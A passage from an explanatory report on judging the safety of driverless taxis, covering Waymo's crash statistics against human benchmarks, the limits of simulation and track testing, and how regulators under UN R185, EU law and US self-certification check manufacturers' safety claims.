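The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) considered whether a reasonable person would have reported to the police each crash that companies had to report to NHTSA. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes might qualify. For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024.

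Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower. Allowing for chance variation in Waymo's 64 crashes, the interval for that reduction is about 60% to 76%. For injury crashes alone the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

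The results varied more by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin result means very little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. Jang, an independent researcher, used a language model to sort 828 crash reports from several companies into the categories of a national sample of human crashes. Crashes in which a turning vehicle cuts across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the driverless share was at most just over half the human share. In the more serious rear-end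 crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit, compared with a one-to-one ratio for human drivers.

Jang's method can't show that driverless cars crash less often. But its results match Waymo's breakdown of which crashes the cars mostly avoid, and the method doesn't rely on Waymo's mileage or Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate.

### Are the comparisons fair?

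The federal government estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%. The airbag comparison shows an 82% reduction without any such correction. Teoh and colleagues instead removed Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver probably wouldn't have reported. That required a lot of judgement, but the result for injuries was much the same.

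Differences in what counts as a crash can also make driverless cars look worse. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Towing is also a poor measure of severity, because fleet operators have a car towed if it can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was, even though the driverless car was more often the stationary one.

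The most awkward disagreement is over San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable ones. These are different outcomes, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low IIHS figure. The road mix may also matter, because Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive, while IIHS used an average for the whole urban area. The published figures don't show whether the IIHS method understates the taxis' advantage because they spend more time on dense, crash-prone streets, or Waymo's method overstates it because the adjustment raises the human rate too much.

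Most comparisons probably put Waymo at a disadvantage because they don't account for time of day. Awan (2026) reports in *Waymo research* that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are 2 to 6 times the average, and that the share of driving done overnight is about four times as large for Waymo's fleet as for human drivers. A company study that matched both time and place over 127 million miles found 359 fewer injury crashes, 53% of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Some of Waymo's advantage therefore comes from hours when many human drivers are tired or drunk, and a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would probably show a smaller advantage.

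Driverless cars have lower injury figures partly because many of them carry no passengers. About half of driverless crashes involve an empty car, which has no occupants to injure. In Jang's sample, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human-driven ones. The share was 44% for driverless cars with a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for the overall result, but it doesn't show how much of the injury reduction is among passengers.

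The evidence on Waymo's safety comes partly from Waymo, which wrote its own studies, took part in the insurance study, and provides the mileage data that IIHS used. Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculations, and the crash reports are public. But the companies write the descriptions in those reports, which can affect the results. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the driverless car hit the other vehicle, but Jang's language model identified only 7 of these from the written descriptions.

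The 82% reduction would disappear entirely only if the human injury rate Waymo uses for comparison were more than five times too high. None of these problems causes an error nearly that large. It is reasonable to conclude that Waymo's taxis have had a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers on the surface streets where they operate, though it would be unwise to rely on the second digit of any percentage.

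The conclusion doesn't extend to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's in San Francisco, though neither fleet had driven many miles. The conclusion also doesn't extend to snow, which Waymo's cities rarely get, or to freeways, which the comparisons exclude.

### Which software drove the miles?

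The 271.3 million miles were driven on many software releases. Waymo's website still uses an older count as an example, with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The current total is about 80, so the next 200 million miles had about 46, or 0.23 per million, roughly half the earlier rate. The overall average of 0.29 describes neither period well. The software may have improved, but changes in the streets, the cities or the way Waymo counts crashes could also have contributed to the drop.

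The average could also hide a release that made the system less safe. Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a single release would have to stay in use for nearly a year and a half to complete the RAND test for deaths.

Injuries give much faster feedback. In a typical month at that pace, Waymo would expect about 11 injury crashes and human drivers about 63, so a release as dangerous as human drivers would stand out almost at once. A release 50% worse than the one before it would cause about 17. The old software could also have that many in a month by chance, so Waymo would more likely than not miss the change if it relied on this count. It needs other evidence to decide whether a release is safe. Waymo says it uses its safety case to make that decision and crash rates only to check the result afterwards.

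### What about deaths?

Human drivers would have caused about 3.6 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles at the 2022 rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 3 at RAND's rate of 1.09.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among the reports up to the end of 2024. That shows little, because human drivers at the national fatality rate would have about an even chance of covering Waymo's 50 million miles without a death. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately for the longer distance, saying it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. But its serious injury category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes Waymo counted were fatal, provided it obtained the police report for every death.

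| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Confidence that the rate is below 1.34 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 49% |

Even this table depends on whether 1.34 is the right benchmark. According to Awan, drivers on surface streets in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston, and a national average is wrong by a factor of about three in each city. An error that large in either direction would put the expected number of deaths for Waymo's miles between about 1 and 11. Three fatal crashes would be strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer if the expected number were 11, but even having no fatal crashes would prove almost nothing if it were 1.

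Several factors suggest that the true benchmark is above 1.34. Surface streets have 2.3 times the fatal crash rate of freeways, and Waymo drives more at night. The national figure also divides deaths by the miles everyone drives, so when two cars collide and one person dies, the total includes both cars' miles. If a fleet mostly collides with other people's cars, its rate includes each fatal crash but only the fleet's own miles.

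Waymo's cars are probably not several times as deadly as human drivers. With three fatal crashes, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate would be about 2.9 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national human rate. The sharp fall in serious injuries also makes a lower death rate plausible, but no count of deaths yet supports a claim that Waymo's cars kill 80% or 95% fewer people. If the fleet keeps up its pace from early 2026, it will reach 578 million miles around the end of 2027. Two deaths or fewer by then would meet RAND's test, but the result would apply to a mixture of software releases, some of which Waymo will have replaced.

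## What can simulation and track tests prove?

Crash counts are available only after new software is released, so developers first test it in simulation, where a computer generates some or all of the street, and on closed tracks, where a real car encounters dummies and staged traffic. Engineers can test how the taxi responds to a person in a dark coat a thousand times without endangering anyone. But the tests cover only the situations engineers choose, and they use an imitation of a real street.

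### From a situation to a test

Engineers usually describe a test situation at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a plain description, such as "a person steps out from behind a parked van as the taxi approaches". A logical scenario expresses this as parameters, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter so a computer or a track crew can run it.

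| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi's speed | 20 to 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Distance when the person comes into view | 5 to 60 m | 23 m |
| Person's walking speed | 0.5 to 3 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Light | Day, dusk or night | Dusk |

The number of concrete scenarios grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion combinations. At 20 seconds per test, a thousand computers would need more than six years to run them all.

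Engineers therefore run a sample. If they draw combinations at random, in the proportions found on real streets, they can estimate a failure rate. They can also choose a set that includes every pair of values, which takes only a couple of hundred tests here but can miss a failure that needs three unusual values at once. Or they can use a search program that moves towards combinations where the taxi nearly hits someone. Searching finds many failures quickly, but in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out that scenarios chosen to expose failures don't directly show how often those failures would happen on the road. ISO 34505, a standard on test cases published in June (ISO, 2025), includes a scenario's frequency among its criteria, alongside how critical and complex it is.

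### Coverage is not a failure rate

Coverage measures how much of a defined set of situations the tests have included. The UN's new regulation on automated driving, R185, makes it part of the safety case. According to passages quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, manufacturers must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they use to decide that coverage of the ODD is reasonable, and assessors consider virtual, track and real-world tests together. Because real-world tests are included, the passages don't support the claim by Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, that miles driven don't count as evidence.

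Suppose the taxi company lists 1,000 types of encounter and tests them all. The taxi fails only one, a person in a dark coat at dusk. If this type makes up one encounter in 100,000 in one city and one in 500 in another, the taxi's failure rate is 200 times as high in the second city. The test report is the same for both cities, with 100% coverage of the list and a 99.9% pass rate.

As with the recordings made at dusk, the company has to weight each result to get a failure rate *r*:

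*r* = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + … + *p*ᵤ*f*ᵤ

Here *p* is a type's share of real encounters and *f* is the chance that the taxi fails in an encounter of that type. The last term covers everything that isn't on the list.

That last term remains even if the taxi passes every listed test. If one real encounter in 10,000 is of an unlisted type and nobody knows how the taxi would behave, those encounters alone could bring the failure rate to 1 in 10,000, five times the limit of 1 in 50,000 in the taxi's safety case. The company can put an upper limit on *p*ᵤ by observing real streets. If 150,000 randomly chosen encounters all match a listed type, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 50,000 encounters are unlisted. But a type as broad as "a pedestrian crosses" matches such a wide range of encounters that a few tests of it show very little about *f*.

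### How to simulate rare events efficiently

Random simulation spends most of its time on encounters in which nothing dangerous happens. Importance sampling, one of the statistical methods that Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, list for getting tighter estimates from limited data, deals with this by running dangerous cases far more often than they really occur and then correcting for it. Engineers who apply the idea to driving often call it accelerated evaluation. They weight each simulated collision by

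weight = natural probability of the situation / probability of choosing it for the test

Suppose that in one encounter in 100,000 a person steps out less than 15 metres ahead of the taxi, and that the taxi hits the person in one of every 50 such cases. The true collision rate is then one in 5 million encounters. To estimate that rate with a standard error of about 20% of its value, engineers would need to see about 25 collisions.

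| | Natural mix | Oversampled mix |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with a close step-out | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Simulations needed for 25 collisions | 125 million | 2,500 |
| Weight of each collision | 1 | 1/50,000 |
| Estimated collision rate | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5 million |

The oversampled test gives the same answer with 50,000 times fewer simulations. But it relies on the traffic model's figure of one in 100,000 for the share of close step-outs. If a new cinema has raised the true share to one in 20,000, each collision should count five times as much, and the real collision rate is one in a million. Running more simulations would not correct this error, and would make the company more confident in the wrong rate.

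The engineers also have to know which encounters are dangerous, because only 1,250 of the 2,500 simulations are of ordinary ones. If the taxi hits someone in one of every million ordinary encounters, perhaps because of a rare software fault, the true rate is six times the estimate, but the simulations would almost certainly not include such a collision.

### What each kind of simulation leaves out

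Simulations differ in how much of the car and the street is real.

| Type | What is real | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed log | Recorded sensor data | The recording doesn't change when the taxi behaves differently |
| Software in the loop | The driving software | The car, sensors and traffic are all models |
| Hardware in the loop | The control computer as well | The computer still receives simulated inputs |
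| Vehicle in the loop | A moving car | The car's software receives a simulated view |
| Mixed reality | The car and its sensor data, with virtual objects added | The added objects may look wrong |
| Learned world model | Recordings used to train a neural network | The network may generate a plausible scene that would never happen |

Replayed logs are easy to run and realistic until the taxi departs from what it did in the recording. Suppose the taxi drove past the crossing in the recording, but the new software stops. The recorded car behind can't react, so it drives straight through the taxi. Counting this as a rear-end crash would wrongly blame the taxi. More elaborate replays add simulated drivers who respond, but then the result depends on how well those drivers behave like people.

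Learned world models, such as the one Waymo has announced, can generate scenes that nobody has recorded. Lambertenghi and Weissl's review warns that a model can match its recordings and still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path. It recommends checking whether new viewpoints look right, whether other road users react sensibly, and whether the simulated camera and lidar agree. It also recommends keeping the test data separate from the data used to train either the driving software or the simulator. If both learned from the same recordings, and nobody in them carries a large mirror across the road, the simulator is unlikely to test how the taxi responds to one.

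No simulator is accurate enough for every test. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said a simulator can be good enough for testing how a car plans its path but unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing.

### Waymo's reconstructed fatal crashes

In 2021 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a simulation of how the company's system would have driven in real fatal crashes. They reconstructed 72 crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and replaced one human driver at a time with the Waymo system. The system sometimes replaced the driver whose unexpected manoeuvre started the conflict and sometimes the driver who had to respond.

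| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

People often start fatal crashes by speeding, driving drunk or running a red light, so any driver who does none of these things would avoid many of the same crashes. This makes the 100% result less impressive than it looks. The responding role is a harder test. In every case where the outcome didn't change, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Rear-end crashes also show the smallest improvement in Waymo's later road record.

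In a 2022 follow-up, Scanlon and colleagues compared the system with NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive driver, in the responding role. The modelled driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's system avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. Most of the benefit therefore came from paying attention, which a good human driver can also do. The study used the same small set of crashes, so the difference in crashes avoided amounts to fewer than five cases.

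These results assume that the reconstructions are accurate, that the other road users would have behaved in much the same way, and that the modelled driver reacts as a real attentive person would. Waymo also ran the simulations itself. The most important limit is that the studies include only crashes that human drivers had. If humans would cause 100 fatal crashes, and the system prevents 85 of them but causes 20 new ones, the total is 35. Reconstructions of past crashes would suggest a total of 15, because they cannot include the 20 new ones.

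### What track tests add

On a track, the brakes, tyres, sensors and delays are real. Engineers can also repeat a test under nearly the same conditions, which matters because a single pass shows little. A taxi that fails half the time in a given situation still has a one in eight chance of passing three runs in a row.

But track tests are slow. A crew that runs 40 tests a day on 200 days a year completes 8,000. To show with 95% confidence that the taxi fails in fewer than one in 50,000 encounters, the crew would need about 150,000 tests without a failure, which would take nearly 19 years. The tests would also have to match the mix of encounters on real streets.

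Parts of a track test are imitations too. A dummy doesn't hesitate or look up from a phone as a pedestrian might, and water from a sprinkler may affect a lidar differently from real rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on artificial rain in perception tests, argues that control and repeatability aren't enough to make simulated conditions credible, and that engineers must also compare those conditions with real-world data.

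Track tests are therefore better for checking a simulator than for estimating a failure rate. The taxi company could run 50 scenarios, including some that the taxi barely passes, both on the track and in simulation, and see where the results differ.

### How far apart are simulated and real results?

A simulator creates false confidence if the car passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm if the car fails only in simulation. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports both errors in a comparison of a small indoor car with its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its track. The study tested two driving programs, one that used a camera and a single neural network, and another that used lidar and separate modules for perception, planning and control. Hitting an obstacle or leaving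 the lane counted as a failure.

| Test | Failures in simulation | Failures of the real car | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy obstacles, either program | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and after a bend, camera program | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and after a bend, lidar program | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera program | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
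| Unfamiliar room, lidar program | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator's predictions were accurate on the easy track, where they were least needed. On the bend, it underestimated one program's performance and overestimated the other's, so no single correction factor could have fixed both errors. When the researchers gave the lidar program the obstacles' exact positions, the real car stopped failing. This showed that the simulator's data had been too clean to reveal a perception problem.

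The simulated car also turned differently from the real one. Its turning radius was 45% smaller on average for left turns but differed by only 14% for right turns, perhaps because the simulation had been calibrated on right turns. Mixed reality matched the real number of failures in every test, but it still needs a physical car and a place to drive it.

*Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) reports a similar gap for a group of small cars that learned to drive in simulation. They collided with each other 0.37 times per 100 metres in a simple simulator, 2.10 times in a digital twin and 4.49 times in the physical lab. Each setting had 27 runs and the results varied widely, so the difference between the last two figures could be partly chance.

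Neither experiment can show how large the gap is for a robotaxi company, whose simulators and cars are far more sophisticated. But they show that a simulator's errors can depend on the driving software, so a simulator that was accurate for one release may not be accurate for the next.

Research on full-size systems often doesn't answer the question either. Of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and Weissl's review, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. A more realistic image may not change what the car does. A high rate of agreement between pass/fail results in simulated and real tests can also mislead. If a car fails 20 of 1,000 real tests but passes all 1,000 in simulation, the results still agree 98% of the time. Lambertenghi and Weissl therefore ask researchers to report false passes and false failures separately.

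### Using real tests to correct a simulator

An imperfect simulator can still save a lot of real testing if its errors are consistent. In *Sim2Val*, Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker Nvidia, run some scenarios both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. Their estimate of real performance is

average of (*F* − β*G*) over the paired runs + average of β*G* over the extra simulations

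where *F* is the real measurement, *G* is the simulated one, and β sets how much weight the simulator gets. Suppose the simulator always shows the taxi passing pedestrians with one metre more clearance than it really leaves. With β close to 1, the paired runs reveal the extra metre, and the first term subtracts it.

The reduction in real runs depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. With plenty of extra simulations, the number of real runs needed falls to about 1 − ρ² times the original. That is 19% if ρ is 0.9, but 75% if ρ is 0.5. In experiments on automated driving and a four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues found that the method consistently made their estimates less uncertain.

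The method is for averages, such as typical clearance, and rare, extreme outcomes are not its stated focus. It would be of little use for studying deaths, because if nobody dies in the real runs, there is no variation in real deaths to compare with the simulator's.

### Deciding whether to trust a simulator

A simulation is credible when there is evidence that it is accurate enough for the conclusion being drawn from it. Assessing credibility starts with managing the toolchain, which includes the scenario database, the models and the program that scores the results. Engineers record who changed what, which version produced each result, and the conditions each model is meant for. Without these records, nobody can tell whether an earlier comparison with track tests still applies.

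Next they validate the simulator against physical tests. *A Comprehensive Approach for the Validation of Virtual Testing Toolchains*, from the international mobility-testing alliance IAMTS, sets out a four-step method for this. A high correlation between simulated and physical results doesn't by itself show that the simulator is accurate, because the speed of a simulated car that always drives 10% too slowly correlates perfectly with the real car's speed. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), which describes a platform that mixes virtual and physical testing, combines correlation with a measure that penalises large errors.

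Sensitivity analysis shows which errors could change a verdict. In the concrete scenario above, the person comes into view 23 metres ahead of a taxi travelling at 50 km/h. The first row is based on a reaction time of half a second and brakes that barely meet the legal minimum.

| Assumption | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 21.9 m | Stops with 1.1 m to spare |
| Brakes 5% weaker | 22.7 m | Stops with 0.3 m to spare |
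| Reaction 0.1 seconds slower | 23.3 m | Hits the person |

Here the engineers should measure the reaction time before they refine the brake model. If the person came into view at 40 metres, neither error would matter.

Uncertainty analysis then estimates how large the errors could plausibly be. If the engineers know the reaction time only to within 0.1 seconds, they shouldn't record this test as a pass. Lambertenghi and Weissl's review suggests leaving such verdicts unresolved until the engineers have better measurements. Running the same simulation a million times wouldn't help, because every run would repeat the same error.

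Regulators have begun to ask for evidence that simulation results are credible. The EU's rules on automated driving already include criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains, according to EUR-Lex. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, published by rFpro, which sells simulators, reports that the draft UN global rules would require manufacturers to document their toolchain's limits, quantify its errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real-world results.

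The first international scheme for qualifying a simulator as a whole is ISO/PAS 34506, *Qualification of virtual test environments*, published on 7 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). It sets criteria and procedures for open-loop tests, such as replayed logs, and closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions affect what happens next. According to *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (Highways News, 5 November 2026), the assessment covers how well the environment performs and how the company developed and uses it. ISO/PAS 34506 is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement than a full international standard. It can support an application for approval under R185 but doesn't replace that regulation's own requirements.

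The contributors quoted by Highways News expect the scheme to increase trust in virtual testing, but it is too new for anyone to have shown that qualified environments predict real results better than others. The scheme doesn't validate individual models, such as those for sensors or vehicle dynamics, so engineers still have to show separately that their simulated tyres and lidar behave realistically. It also doesn't evaluate the automated driving system, so a taxi tested in a fully qualified environment could still be unsafe.

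## How do vehicle regulators check a company's safety claims?

The taxi company now has a safety case, simulation results and track tests, and it wants to carry passengers. In some countries, someone outside the company must examine this evidence first. Europe, Japan and many other places use type approval, under which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator steps in later if it finds a problem.

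### When the UN rules take effect

The UN forum adopted both of its regulations on automated driving on 24 June 2026. R185 sets up type approval under the 1958 treaty. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, and it does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member should start bringing some or all of such a regulation into its national rules, and must give written reasons if it decides it can't.

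UN News expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month, but governments can object to R185 until the end of January 2027. Under the United Nations notice, a country that accepts R185 can still delay applying it.

Authorities may have to handle their first applications without final guidance. A guidance document, meant to explain the requirements and the evidence that would satisfy them, went to the UN forum in November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum may adopt it in March 2027. Some governments wanted it sooner, but others thought a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

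National rules can also go further than the UN texts. China published a mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs says it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that China's delegate had told a UN meeting in January that the national rules build on the draft of GTR 26 but are more detailed. A car designed only to meet GTR 26 might therefore not qualify in China.

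### An application under R185

If the taxi company applies to the approval authority of one European country, the authority can give much of the detailed work to a technical service, a testing organisation it has designated.

As part of the assessment, R185 requires the company to have an audited safety management system (SMS), the processes it uses to find, control and monitor risks over the whole life of the ADS. An auditor might pick a known problem, such as late recognition at dusk, and trace it through the records to see who reported it, who judged the risk and when the fix reached the cars. An auditor at Uber's self-driving unit before the Tempe crash would quickly have found that it had no formal safety plan. But a well-run company can still misjudge its software, so passing the audit doesn't show that a particular car is safe.

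While the guidance was being prepared, there was a dispute over how much the audit should demand. The draft described safety assurance as an "evidence-based" process to ensure that safety measures remain effective. One proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would delete "evidence-based" and describe a process "to monitor the effectiveness of" those measures. A company that monitored a safety measure as it stopped working could satisfy the proposed wording but not the draft's.

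The assessor also reviews the safety case, including the evidence that the taxi meets the "competent and careful" standard and that the company's simulators are credible. A good assessor would look for defeaters, for example by asking how many of the million recordings at crossings were made at dusk.

R185 lists requirements in two sections and explains how to assess them in another. Britain pointed out in a September 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that some requirements have no specific assessment provision and some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement. Two authorities could fill such a gap differently, and a company is free to apply to the more lenient one.

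Japan has also raised a problem with "end-to-end" systems, which use one AI model for the whole driving task. In the taxi's safety case, an assessor can follow an error from the camera image to the label "shadow" to the decision not to brake. An end-to-end model may never produce such a label. In its paper, Japan warns that investigators may struggle to see how such a model reached a decision, reproduce that decision, or find the root cause of a crash. It proposes that regulators first identify the issues and then consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements.

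### What a few confirmatory tests can show

The assessor also runs confirmatory tests, but can't run enough of them to measure how often the taxi fails. If the taxi passes 50 randomly chosen tests, the assessor can say with 95% confidence only that it fails fewer than about 6% of such tests, while the company claims in its safety case at most one late recognition in 50,000 encounters.

The tests are much better at checking the company's records. Suppose the assessor picks 50 recorded passes at random and repeats them. If a share *w* of all the recorded passes are wrong, the chance of finding at least one wrong result is

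1 − (1 − *w*)⁵⁰

An assessor who checks 50 of the company's recorded passes at random has an over 99% chance of finding at least one that is wrong if one in 10 is wrong, but only about a 40% chance if one in 100 is. The assessor would probably catch a company whose simulator was badly wrong in general, but could easily miss one whose simulator was wrong only at dusk. An assessor who suspects a problem at dusk can catch that too by choosing all 50 tests from dusk. The company should not be able to choose the tests or learn about them far in advance.

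Under guidance proposed in August 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor gives the results of a failed test to the manufacturer, which runs the same test itself, so a failure doesn't lead straight to refusal. If the manufacturer's results are consistent with the assessor's, it develops a remedy and sends the assessor evidence. If they differ, the two sides discuss why and agree on what to do next.

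This is fair to the manufacturer, since a misplaced dummy or a wet patch of track can spoil a test. But the manufacturer may fix only the scenario that failed. If the safety case predicted a pass and the taxi hit the dummy, the argument contains a mistake that may also affect predictions nobody has tested. The assessor should ask what caused the failure as well as how the manufacturer fixed it.

The authority can then grant or refuse approval. The company has to meet every requirement, so an inadequate SMS, an unconvincing safety case, simulators that lack credibility or missing data-recording equipment could each justify refusal. If the authority grants approval, other countries that apply R185 recognise it without repeating the assessment. When Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also apply to authorities "receiving" an approval, Britain's delegate answered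 that they apply only to the authority that grants it. A country that accepts the taxi may therefore have nobody able to judge its safety case.

### After approval

Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles on the road and report what Connected Automated Driving describes as "critical and significant occurrences". Each vehicle must also record safety-relevant data so that investigators can reconstruct what the ADS did. If the reports show that the safety case was wrong, the authority has grounds to question the approval.

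Crash data accumulates slowly, so regulators are also interested in warning signs. The European Commission presented research on two of them to a UN working group in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The data came from a large American study of ordinary drivers and included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The researchers measured how well each warning sign separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision if nobody reacts scored 0.832.

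These scores are good, but not good enough for a useful alarm for individual events. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of crashes and also flags 20% of ordinary driving, which is roughly what such scores allow. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, there are 25,000 false alarms for every crash caught. A regulator could still use a rising share of flagged stretches as a warning that a fleet is getting less safe. The indicators would first need testing on automated vehicles, which may keep different distances than human drivers do and crash in different ways.

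Software updates make monitoring more important, because the version an authority approved may no longer run on any car. According to another summary in GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system", under which regulators would audit how a company handles its data, training, verification and changes. Companies would then not need a new approval for each model update, so they could fix a dangerous fault quickly. But the authority would rely more on the company's processes and less on its own examination of the software.

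### The European Union's rules

The EU has had binding rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. Like R185, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) provides for an assessment of the ADS safety concept, an audit of the SMS, and tests. It also covers the competence of the auditors and assessors. To help authorities apply it, the European Commission (2025) has added guidance in stages, first on general interpretation, then on safety management and remote management, and then on the ODD and tests by the authority.

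EU law also capped driverless vehicles at 1,500 registrations of each type a year under a small-series scheme that exempted them from some other vehicle rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself between a drop-off point and a parking space. Driverless taxis don't benefit from this change.

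The parking rules are much more concrete than a general safety case. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path. Regulators can demand this at low speed because even a car whose brakes barely meet the legal minimum stops from 30 km/h in about 5.4 metres once it starts braking. The regulation lists tests such as placing an object behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The manufacturer selects the tests relevant to its car parks, and the authority sets the pass criteria and can demand more scenarios.

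Even these tests depend on a decision by the manufacturer. Many use the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies what that is. If it chooses a standing child, the car could pass every such test without anyone checking whether it would stop for a sitting toddler. An authority could ask for an extra test if whoever read the documents noticed the gap.

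### Are public roads a laboratory?

Eriksson argued in 2026 that the EU regulation turns public roads into an extended laboratory. The objection is serious because authorities approve a vehicle before anyone knows its rate of serious harm, and the manufacturer then collects much of the missing evidence in traffic. Volunteers in an experiment normally know about it and can refuse, but a pedestrian crossing the road has not volunteered and may get none of the benefit.

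Defenders of staged deployment can reply that simulation and track testing never remove all uncertainty, so any driverless taxi service exposes the first people who encounter it on public streets to some risk. A company can at least limit that risk by starting with a few cars in easy conditions and expanding only when the evidence is good.

How much a small start helps depends on how quickly the company reacts. Suppose a new release causes one serious injury per 2 million kilometres, five times the rate that the city accepts. It takes about as many injuries to reveal this in a small fleet as in a large one, because the statistics depend on distance and not on the number of cars. But the cars keep driving while people investigate. If each taxi covers 6,000 kilometres a month, and a month passes before the company stops them, the extra delay has these effects:

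| Taxis | Distance in that month | Serious injuries expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600,000 km | 0.3 |
| 1,500 | 9 million km | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 60 million km | 30 |

Warning signs help more, because a company that acts on near misses may find the problem before anyone is injured. Monitoring must also be able to stop the expansion. A fixed limit of 1,500 registrations a year restricts the harm, but another 1,500 vehicles can follow the next year regardless of how the first ones performed. Staged deployment is easier to defend when the authority decides in advance which results would hold the fleet at its current size and which would take it off the road. Without such rules, Eriksson's comparison to a laboratory is if anything too generous, because a proper laboratory has rules for ending an experiment.

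### The United States: certification by the manufacturer

No federal authority has to approve the taxi's safety case before the taxi drives on American streets. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection. None of these standards yet sets a general requirement for how well an ADS must drive. NHTSA can buy vehicles and test them, investigate suspected defects, and order a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

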